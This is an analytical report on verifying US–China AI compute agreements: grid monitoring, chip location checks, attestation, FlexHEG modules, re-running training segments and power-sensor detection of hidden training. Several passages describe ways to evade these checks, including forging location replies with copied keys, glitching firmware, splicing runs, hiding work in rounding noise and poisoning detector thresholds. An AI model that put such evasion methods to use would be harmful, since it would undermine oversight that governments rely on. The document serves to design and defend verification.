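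Whistleblowers can reveal a data center however little power it uses. Their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are, and large training runs require a lot of staff. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate, a run on 100,000 H100s would have one every half hour. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that matching those 100,000 H100s would take about 170,000 Ascends. If the Ascends were as reliable as Meta's chips, the run would be interrupted about every 18 minutes.

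Domestic production makes it harder to reach people who know about chip deliveries. Brokers and freight agents in several countries may know about a smuggled Nvidia server, and some have talked to journalists or prosecutors. But nearly everyone who handles a Huawei delivery lives in China, where talking to a foreign inspector could be dangerous. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but concede that it's unclear how well such programs would work. Intelligence agencies don't need the host country's permission to gather evidence, though they may struggle to convince a third country of their findings without revealing their sources.

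### Monitoring the power grid

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimated how well this might work in the United States for clusters of 16 to 2,048 H100s. The MIRI draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Sixteen H100s and the rest of their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 with cooling, which is roughly as much as 20 American households.

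That is too much for a home, and it would stand out even at most businesses. Only 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of those use far less power at night. Parshall measures how steady a customer's power use is with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a cluster that trains day and night is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. A utility could list customers with load factors that high and send someone to look.

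Utilities have already found hidden loads of about this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro looked for stolen power by comparing the power entering parts of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and it eventually reduced theft by more than 80 percent. This is only a partial precedent, because a data center that pays its bill creates no difference between those two figures. Inspectors would have to recognize the site from its pattern of electricity use.

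If a cluster shares a meter with a much larger customer, its pattern may no longer be visible, and Parshall turns to random inspections. He assumes that the larger customer has to use at least five times as much power as the cluster. About 235,000 American sites are big enough for a cluster of 16 chips. The chance that inspectors find at least one hidden cluster is approximately:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − hidden clusters ÷ possible sites)^number of visits**

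About 131 such clusters would need two years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Each random visit would have a one in 1,800 chance of finding one of them, so inspectors would need about 5,300 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Over two years, that is about 2,650 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 workplaces that the American safety regulator OSHA inspects annually.

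Parshall also calculates a more cautious set of figures, which allow for small clusters at much larger sites:

| Size of forbidden run | Visits a year for a 90 percent chance | For 95 percent | For 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 33,142 | 39,966 | 52,943 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 5,350 | 6,748 | 9,780 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 621 | 804 | 1,220 |

Small training runs require the most visits because they use the fewest clusters. A run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations might use only one, so inspectors would have to visit almost every possible site to find it. These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site.

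The required chance of detection depends on how much a government could gain by cheating. In Parshall's model, a rational government complies if the chance of being caught is at least the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. A 50 percent chance is enough if the gain equals the penalty, but inspectors need a 95 percent chance if the government thinks a forbidden AI model is worth nineteen times the penalty.

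### Would grid monitoring work in China?

Parshall's conclusion applies to a domestic case, in which inspectors trust the meter readings. In China, American inspectors would get those readings from state-owned grid companies, so the government they were checking could alter the data.

Inspectors could check some of the readings with their own meters. The power entering a substation equals the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so a trusted meter upstream can reveal false readings downstream. But the United States has around 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighborhoods. If China has a similar number, foreign inspectors could meter only a small share of them. China might also refuse to give a rival a detailed map of its power grid.

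The number of inspections would also change, because it rises in proportion to the number of possible sites. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and industry uses a much larger share of it, so China probably has several times as many large industrial customers. With three times as many possible sites, finding the 131 clusters would take about 8,000 visits a year instead of 2,649.

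The difference could matter most for large hidden sites. Parshall calculates that a single site would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in two years. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask a load of that size, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. They belong to well-documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking. China probably has more such sites. About half of the American sites' power comes from their own generators, which the study of the public grid mostly doesn't cover.

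Beijing could also order state-owned firms to take part, whereas a private company has to find other businesses that are willing. OSHA's inspectors work under their own country's laws, but an agreement would need to give foreigners the right to make thousands of surprise visits a year to Chinese factories, far more than American inspectors ever made to Soviet missile sites.

### Are less efficient chips easier to find?

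Huawei's chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same computing power, which should make a hidden site easier to spot. The figures below for Nvidia's GB200 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the older Ascend 910C, come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The figures for Huawei's two newer systems, which use the Ascend 950DT, come from Huawei's published specifications. The last two columns are calculated from speed on 16-bit numbers and don't include cooling for the building.

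| System | Speed (quadrillion operations per second) | Listed power | Power for 100,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX H100 server | 7.9 | 10.2 kW | 130 MW | 7,800 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 180 | 145 kW | 80 MW | 12,500 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 300 | 559 kW | 185 MW | 5,400 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, one cabinet | 31.1 | 100 kW | 320 MW | 3,100 |
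| Huawei Atlas 650E server | 3.4 | 14.5 kW | 420 MW | 2,400 |

An Ascend site therefore needs about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much power as an H100 site with the same computing capacity. The newer Ascend systems are less energy-efficient than the older one, partly because the 950DT is slower than the 910C at this kind of arithmetic.

The listed figures may exaggerate the gap because they are power ratings rather than measurements. Parshall notes that H100 servers typically run at about 80 percent of their rated power. Huawei's cabinets may run even further below theirs. The gap is also smaller when only the chips are compared. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists a Huawei card that draws up to 600 watts and has 43 percent of an H100's speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need up to 140 megawatts for the Huawei cards, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100s.

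Even so, the extra power Huawei's chips need could push some sites over the threshold for satellite detection. Huawei's full Atlas 950 system has 128 computing cabinets and 32 communications cabinets, and covers about 1,000 square meters, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*. The computing cabinets alone would draw 12.8 megawatts and supply about 4,000 H100-equivalents. The same computing power would take about 5 megawatts with H100s and a little over 3 with GB200s, and satellites might miss a site drawing either amount.

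The extra power only makes a site easier to find if it has about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites should be able to spot a site of 100,000 whether it draws 80 megawatts or 320, and they would miss a site of a few hundred whichever of these chips it used. A single CloudMatrix 384 provides about 300 H100-equivalents and draws little more than half a megawatt. Huawei had deployed more than a thousand of them by September 2026.

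Chinese sites will become harder to spot as the chips improve. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in 2028. If each chip used no more power than today's, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 160 megawatts with the 960 and 80 with the 970. The power savings will probably be smaller. Epoch AI expects most of the added speed to come from putting more or larger dies in each package, and more silicon usually needs more power.

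Nvidia's chips are also improving, which makes undeclared American data centers harder for China to find. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that held for training, an American site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run on about 15 megawatts, and one with 10,000 would be far below the threshold for satellite detection. Rubin chips smuggled into China would be just as efficient, so American satellites could have more trouble finding a hidden Nvidia site there than a hidden Huawei one.

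### Training across many small sites

All these thresholds assume that a training run occupies one large site. In distributed training, many sites train copies of the same model and exchange updates only occasionally, so they don't need the very fast links used inside a data center. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that distributed training costs more but is harder to detect by heat and power use, which makes chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections more important. The evidence comes mainly from a simulation, and the largest published experiment he cites used only about half as much computation as the MIRI draft's ceiling. But the methods are improving, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

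China's networks would make little difference. Internet connections there are somewhat slower on average than American ones, but Rahman finds that this barely affects the result, and long-distance delays don't matter much either.

Slower chips would help inspectors a little. On Parshall's assumptions about cooling and typical use, a cluster with the computing power of sixteen H100s would draw about 38 kilowatts if built with CloudMatrix hardware and up to 65 with the Atlas 950, compared with 26 for the H100s themselves. Fewer businesses use enough electricity to hide a load that large, so inspectors would have fewer places to visit. Each cluster would also contain more chips, and if they failed as often as Nvidia's, more technicians would have to know the cluster's location to repair them.

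## Security features built into chips that the other side designed

Inspectors could search less if chips reported where they were and what they were running. Nvidia's chips already have some of the necessary parts. But the reports depend on secret keys that the chip's maker installs, so a government that distrusts the maker, whether Nvidia or Huawei, has little reason to trust the reports.

### Signed replies, attestation and licenses

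An on-chip mechanism usually relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The chip signs messages with a private key stored on it. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The manufacturer certifies that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The keys and the circuits that protect them are the chip's root of trust.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

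**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A chip that replies to a landmark within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometers of it. A chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometers away, because its reply to a landmark there would take at least 30 milliseconds. Delaying its reply could only make the chip seem farther away. Satellite navigation is less reliable because GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center and are too easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

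IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the shortcomings of timed replies have received too little attention. CSET still prefers timed replies, backed up by physical inspections, to the alternatives.

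Attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software it is running. As the chip starts up, a small built-in program computes a short code from each piece of software before running it, and any change to the software would change the code. The chip signs the list of codes, and a verifier compares them with those of approved software. But the same approved program might train a small legal model or a large illegal one, so it would also have to keep accurate records of its work.

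Chips can also be made to run only with a current license. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that new firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, could add this requirement to existing AI chips. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the license as a signed file that expires. In offline licensing, someone can carry the file into the data center on a disk, so the chip needs no internet connection. A regulator could withhold renewal until auditors received evidence that the owner was following the rules.

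Anyone who copied a chip's private key could defeat the location check by answering from a computer beside the landmark while the chip ran somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting that key as the main security problem. Petrie and Aarne also describe an attack on the firmware, in which a precisely timed jolt in the voltage, just as the chip checks a signature, can make it accept unapproved software.

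The manufacturer has easier ways to cheat, such as keeping a copy of every key it installs, issuing certificates for chips that don't exist, or signing a second version of the firmware that produces false reports. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each chip by differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. It could make copied keys useless, but someone both governments trust would first have to record each chip's fingerprint.

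### The H20 dispute

Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip and to provide proof. The regulator noted that some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. It cited no test that had found a backdoor in an H20.

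Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips have none of these and never should. The post compares hardware kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages it encrypted. Researchers soon found flaws in the chip. Nvidia argues that any built-in control gives hackers a single point to attack, but it accepts monitoring software that customers choose to use.

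Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the matter, because the company would presumably have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed, and outsiders can't easily rule out a hidden function in a proprietary chip. Beijing also had a commercial reason to complain, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by August 12, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Officials who really feared a backdoor would have started with that work, but officials might also have started there to give Huawei a safe first market.

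### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is the American tracking proposal closest to becoming law. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which would require businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. Five days earlier, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

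The Chip Security Act might not change the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism can be anything from a hardware feature to periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move the chips beforehand.

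The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that tracking features could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that location software couldn't read the chips' computations. It adds that companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion.

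Beijing is unlikely to find that reassuring, since the companies are American. The Act would also give Washington information about Nvidia's chips abroad but give Beijing none about the far larger number in the United States. It would not cover Huawei's chips, which never go through an American exporter.

### Would Washington believe a Huawei key?

Suppose Beijing declares a data center with 100,000 Huawei Ascend chips, then moves 20,000 of them to a secret site. If Huawei kept copies of the chips' private keys, a few ordinary servers at the declared site could reply in place of the missing chips, on time and with valid signatures. An inspector who relied on the signatures would miss the gap, which a count of the chips in the racks would reveal.

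Beijing could also leave chips out of the system. Landmark servers can only check the locations of registered chips, so they wouldn't detect an Ascend that Huawei never registered. Location checks therefore can't replace counting chips at the factory.

A treaty would also need more precise locations than export controls do. An exporter may only want to know that a chip is still in Malaysia, but inspectors need to know that it is in a particular building. A landmark in Seoul could at best show that a chip in Beijing was within about 950 kilometers of Seoul, an area that includes much of northeastern China. So inspectors would need landmarks at or near the declared data centers, in locked equipment that the host couldn't alter.

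The country checking a data center worries that the chips will send false reports, while the country that owns the data center worries that a foreign chipmaker could spy on it or shut it down.

| Chips and location | Can the other government trust the reports? | Does the owner risk foreign control? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | Washington mostly can, if Chinese engineers haven't extracted the keys | Yes, from the United States |
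| Huawei chips in China | Washington can't | No |
| Nvidia chips in the United States | Beijing can't | No |

When a Chinese company replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, China becomes less dependent on an American company, but Washington can no longer trust the reports from the new chips. Beijing already has the same problem with reports from American data centers.

Washington may lose less than it seems from China's move to domestic chips, because reports from Nvidia's chips would have been useful in an agreement only if Beijing had allowed them, and the H20 dispute suggests that it would have resisted. With both American and Chinese chips in use, both governments need a root of trust that neither controls.

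### Open designs, sampled chips and shared keys

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss ways rival blocs could come to trust the same hardware, such as publishing the design of its security parts. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for roots of trust, which anyone can examine for backdoors. But public review may miss a subtle weakness. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Engineers from both countries could make it harder to hide such weaknesses by justifying every design choice to one another or by developing a new design together.

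A good chip design doesn't help if the factory builds something different. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing staff from each major bloc at the plants to take perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for extensive testing, including detailed imaging of the circuits.

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand at random, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, and a 95 percent chance with a batch of 3,000. The arithmetic is the same as for random visits to possible data centers. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips this year, as Epoch AI estimates, inspectors would test about 1,500 of them. They would almost certainly find at least one of 17,000 altered Ascends, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided they could recognize the alteration. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the sample would have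 a one in a thousand chance of including that device.

Inspectors also can't tell from images of the circuits whether the factory kept a copy of the private key. One solution would be for each chip to generate its own key after leaving the production line, with inspectors from both countries present to certify it.

Both governments could also hold keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set its rules. If a change needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, neither could secretly alter what the chips did. Requiring both signatures is riskier for license renewals, because either government could shut down the other's data centers by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider extending permissions during disagreements and falling back on a basic set of rules, but that would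 also give a cheating state more time.

Another of their ideas is to put two security processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs don't match. If Huawei's processor sent a false report, it wouldn't match the American one's, and the device would lock. The two processors would need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one box inside another, each made by a different bloc. This protects better against lying than against sabotage, because either side could lock the other's devices by deliberately making its own processor give the wrong output.

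### A separate security module

These ideas are parts of a larger proposal called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. In a FlexHEG device, a guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure surrounds the hardware. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough if the device only verifies what the chip did, but a device that enforces limits must permanently disable the chip when somebody tries to break in.

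FlexHEG could be especially useful for Chinese chips because its guarantee processor doesn't depend on the AI chip being trustworthy, though it does need accurate data. Petrie and Aarne warn that a module plugged into an expansion slot might receive false readings, because the data passes through other components first. They prefer to build the processor into the network card, which handles the traffic between chips. Any data an Ascend chip exchanged with the rest of a cluster through that card would then be visible to the processor.

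The options differ in how soon they could be ready:

| Option | State of development | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware for existing chips | Nvidia's chips already support attestation | Under $1 million for location checks, according to IAPS, but the chip designer has to cooperate |
| Module added to existing chips | Researchers have a prototype that measures power use | Under two years to design and test one version, according to a 2024 estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
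| Security circuits in new chips | Proposed | One to four years to reach all leading designs, according to Petrie and Aarne |
| Two processors from rival blocs | Proposed, with the technical details unsettled | Might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent, in Aarne and Petrie's example |

Petrie and Aarne guess that data center owners would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy regulations, and 20 percent with high-level political support. At the MIRI draft's price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, an extra 5 percent on 100,000 chips would come to about $160 million. Two governments that wanted an agreement could afford that, but they would have more trouble getting the modules ready and fitted in time. Petrie and Aarne wanted them available by 2027, before developers finished the large data centers planned for the rest of the decade.

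### Several Chinese designers and many older chips

Huawei's Chinese competitors design their own chips, so inspectors would have to examine several roots of trust. Each designer would also have to write and sign its own firmware. According to Aarne and Petrie, commercial security features are often so closely tied to a company's other technology that a government can't easily order competitors to copy them.

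The security features would also need to cover chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's count attributed about 200,000 H100-equivalents to these companies, enough for a very large training run if the owners could link the chips efficiently. Beijing could order every company to use the same security module. Having several designers would then be mainly an engineering problem, because the module would have to work with each company's servers and networks.

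Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody can add new circuits to them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in security would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. If Huawei started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

China could take longer than the estimate, which depends on new chips arriving fast enough to make the old ones obsolete. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so they have good reason to keep old chips running. An agreement that restricted new production would give them more reason to do so.

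Petrie and Aarne therefore see added modules as especially important for countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips. Inspectors would still have to find the old chips before anyone could attach modules to them. Petrie and Aarne expect a census to find nearly all of these chips fairly easily, because most belong to a few multinational companies that keep records for export controls. A census is much less likely to find smuggled chips or Ascends.

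A country with its own chip industry could also start making chips without the security features, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would prevent it. While China depended on foreign factories, the United States and its partners could have insisted that every new chip carry the module. Inspectors would now have to check for the module at Chinese plants, where they would also be counting the chips.

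### Enforcing export controls and verifying an agreement

IAPS argues that export controls are a good place to test verification methods that an AI agreement might need later. Engineers could learn a lot about timed replies by trying them on thousands of exported chips. But a system that works against smugglers, who may give up if evasion costs too much, may not work against a government, which has laboratories that can attack a chip's keys and can order its own chipmaker to help.

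Export enforcement and an agreement also require different rules. Washington can impose tracking on exported chips without asking Beijing, and an American company can run the landmark servers. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that China objected to the package of bills that includes the Chip Security Act. For an agreement, both governments would have to approve the design, and the same checks would have to apply in both countries. A joint body could run the landmark servers and send both governments the same results.

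Remote shutdown would probably be the hardest feature to agree on. Beijing's complaint about the H20 was partly about shutdown, and Nvidia has its own reasons for rejecting hardwired shutdown controls. An agreement could instead use chips that can only report, which would leave their owners in control. If the reports stopped, the other government could demand an inspection. Both sides would find this easier to accept, but it would depend on inspectors reaching the site before a forbidden training run was finished.

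## Checking workloads without relying on the chip

Inspectors who distrust a chip's own reports can check its work from outside. They can record the data that enters and leaves a data center, measure its electricity use, and rerun samples of the declared work on other machines. Baker and colleagues base two of their six verification layers on these methods, one using network taps and the other using power meters and similar sensors. Rerunning samples shows whether the declared work is genuine, while taps and meters help show whether anything else ran alongside it. Some of these methods work the same way whoever made the chips, but others depend on details that inspectors know far better for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's.

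### Instruments that both countries could make

Unlike AI chips, meters and network taps don't have to be made in the most advanced chip plants. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could make these devices together in older plants, or test each other's. They think the work might take as little as several months, compared with years for new security features inside AI chips. China has many older plants, so its domestic industry could even help with this kind of verification.

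Harack and colleagues wanted their conclusions to hold in bad conditions, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a large training run over many small data centers and lose little efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

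They judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computations today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. In their scheme, each data center produces hashes of its data and code, which are short codes calculated from the files. Changing a file changes its hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Both states build, maintain and guard a neutral data center, which later checks that the real files match the hashes and tests whether the work followed the rules.

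The hashes can come from security features in the AI chips or from new hardware in the network. Using the chips' security features again requires trusting the chips' maker. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network version remain open.

### One declared training run, step by step

Suppose a Chinese lab declares that it will train a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, using 20,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes twice as much computation again, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out. This gives a simple formula:

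**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The run therefore needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes about a month if the chips average 30 percent of their top speed.

Before the training run, the lab gives inspectors hashes of its code and training data. The inspectors help choose the model's random starting point and the order of the data, which makes it harder for the lab to prepare a fake run in advance. During the run, the lab saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 50 steps and sends the inspectors its hash. A run of 500,000 steps produces 10,000 checkpoints. The lab has to store them all, which takes about 4 petabytes at two bytes per parameter.

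Once the lab has sent all its hashes, the inspectors choose 300 of the 10,000 segments at random. The lab delivers the checkpoints and data for those segments to the trusted data center, where the inspectors compare them with the hashes. The center's computers start from the first checkpoint in each segment, repeat the 50 steps, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the lab faked 1 percent of the segments, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one. The check repeats only 3 percent of the computation, which would take a month on 600 Ascends.

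The lab also needs to know that nobody will steal its model. In the facility Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the government under inspection controls everything that leaves the building.

A lab could still join pieces of two genuine runs and present them as one. Only the join would be false, so random sampling would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues suggest running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters or checking that the model does unusually well on the data from its latest training steps. Researchers have tried such tests only in limited experiments, and a lab might find a way to cheat that nobody has thought of.

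### Would the re-run match?

The comparison is simple only if both machines get the same answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds a huge number of values in parallel, in an order that depends on its circuits and its software.

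Two chips of the same type can produce results that are identical down to the last bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed this by running trained language models on Nvidia A100s at two cloud companies. The software versions, the number format, the way the model was split across chips and the number of requests in each batch all had to be the same. The main exception was a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. An operator would need to record only one extra number, the batch size, for each pass through the model.

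Results from different Nvidia chip models don't match so easily. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared seven matrix multiplications on the A100, L40S and H100. With Nvidia's standard library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three chips. Where two chips gave different results, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of the protein model AlphaFold 3, cites earlier work that found differences in neural networks' outputs across 75 kinds of processors.

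Tiny differences can grow, because a language model that picks one different word will often write a different answer from there on. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a test in which changing the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs shifted a model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the variation. But an A100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed, according to Nvidia's published figures.

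Each training step starts from the result of the last one, so differences can build up, which is a good reason to compare short segments. If inspectors re-ran the Chinese lab's segments on Nvidia chips, they could accept a close match instead of an exact one. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the random variation from hardware was small compared with the signs of cheating. But Cankaya warns that an operator could hide messages or unreported work in differences that inspectors attribute to rounding.

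### Exact results on different chips

Re-running a workload exactly doesn't always require the same kind of chip. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any training step and get identical bits on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary computer processors or Apple's chips. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Where the machines handle numbers differently, it limits all of them to what the least capable one can do. For instance, Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes the other machines do the same.

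Huawei's Ascend is not on the list of supported hardware. Somebody would have to write and test an Ascend version, and the lab would have to use it from the first day of training. Training would also be somewhat slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* reports that fixing the order of sums reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 percent in one case. At that rate, the month-long run would take about a week longer.

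At least one Chinese lab has already done part of this work. DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic, so repeating a computation on the same machine always gives the same result. Cankaya reports that the company claims little loss of speed. But a deterministic Ascend cluster could still produce different results from an Nvidia cluster running the same computation.

Inspectors could also reproduce one chip's results on another. Cankaya built a program that runs on an ordinary processor and exactly reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips, including a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. The program relies on other researchers' measurements of how those chips add numbers, and on a 4-gigabyte table of chip outputs for a single mathematical function. Inspectors would need the same kind of knowledge about the Ascend to reproduce its results.

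Imitation is also extremely slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating a chip takes on the order of 10,000 times as much computation as using the real one. At that rate, imitating one 50-step segment of the Chinese lab's run would take as much computation as the entire run. Inspectors could use imitation to check a few individual calculations, but it couldn't replace real Ascend chips.

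### Ascends in the trusted data center

The simplest solution is to put both kinds of chips in the trusted data center. The 600 Ascends in the example are 0.04 percent of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Even to check fifty such runs at once, inspectors would need only 2 percent of that output.

The facility would need more than one kind of American chip anyway, because Google trains its models on TPUs, which it designs itself. Ascends would add another set of servers, spare parts and specialists, and chips from Cambricon or Alibaba would each add one more. The software might be harder to support than the chips. Cankaya found that a major update to Nvidia's libraries changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, so the facility would have to keep every version a lab had used.

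American inspectors would also have to worry about Huawei's Ascend chips inside the facility. A chip with a hidden function could detect a faked segment and produce the result the lab had declared. The lab could hide the instructions for doing this in the files it delivered for re-running. Inspectors could make this harder by taking Ascends at random from declared data centers instead of accepting a special delivery from Huawei.

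Baker and colleagues suggest also having the lab convert its code to run on the inspectors' own hardware. The result from Nvidia chips wouldn't match exactly, but a large difference would expose a fake. Combining the exact comparison on Ascends with the approximate one on Nvidia chips would be a stronger check than either alone. Chinese inspectors could check an American run the same way, with the roles of the two kinds of chip reversed.

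### What a power meter can show

Re-running a genuine workload doesn't show whether the chips also did other work. Chips draw electricity in different patterns during training and ordinary use, and a sensor on the power supply can record those patterns without relying on the chip.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current it drew over 23.4 hours of work. A detection program learned only the patterns of permitted activity, which were idling, reading prompts and generating text. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

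This approach should suit Ascends fairly well, because inspectors record the permitted patterns on the same chips they will monitor and don't need a library of examples from other chips. But they would need new recordings for each chip design and each kind of permitted work. They would also need to record on several days, since recordings from a single day led to false alarms on 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days.

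A government could also cheat by slipping training into the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in all, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The program then completely missed one kind of disguised training and raised no alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and later run some training themselves to check whether the alarm still worked. The test also used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model.

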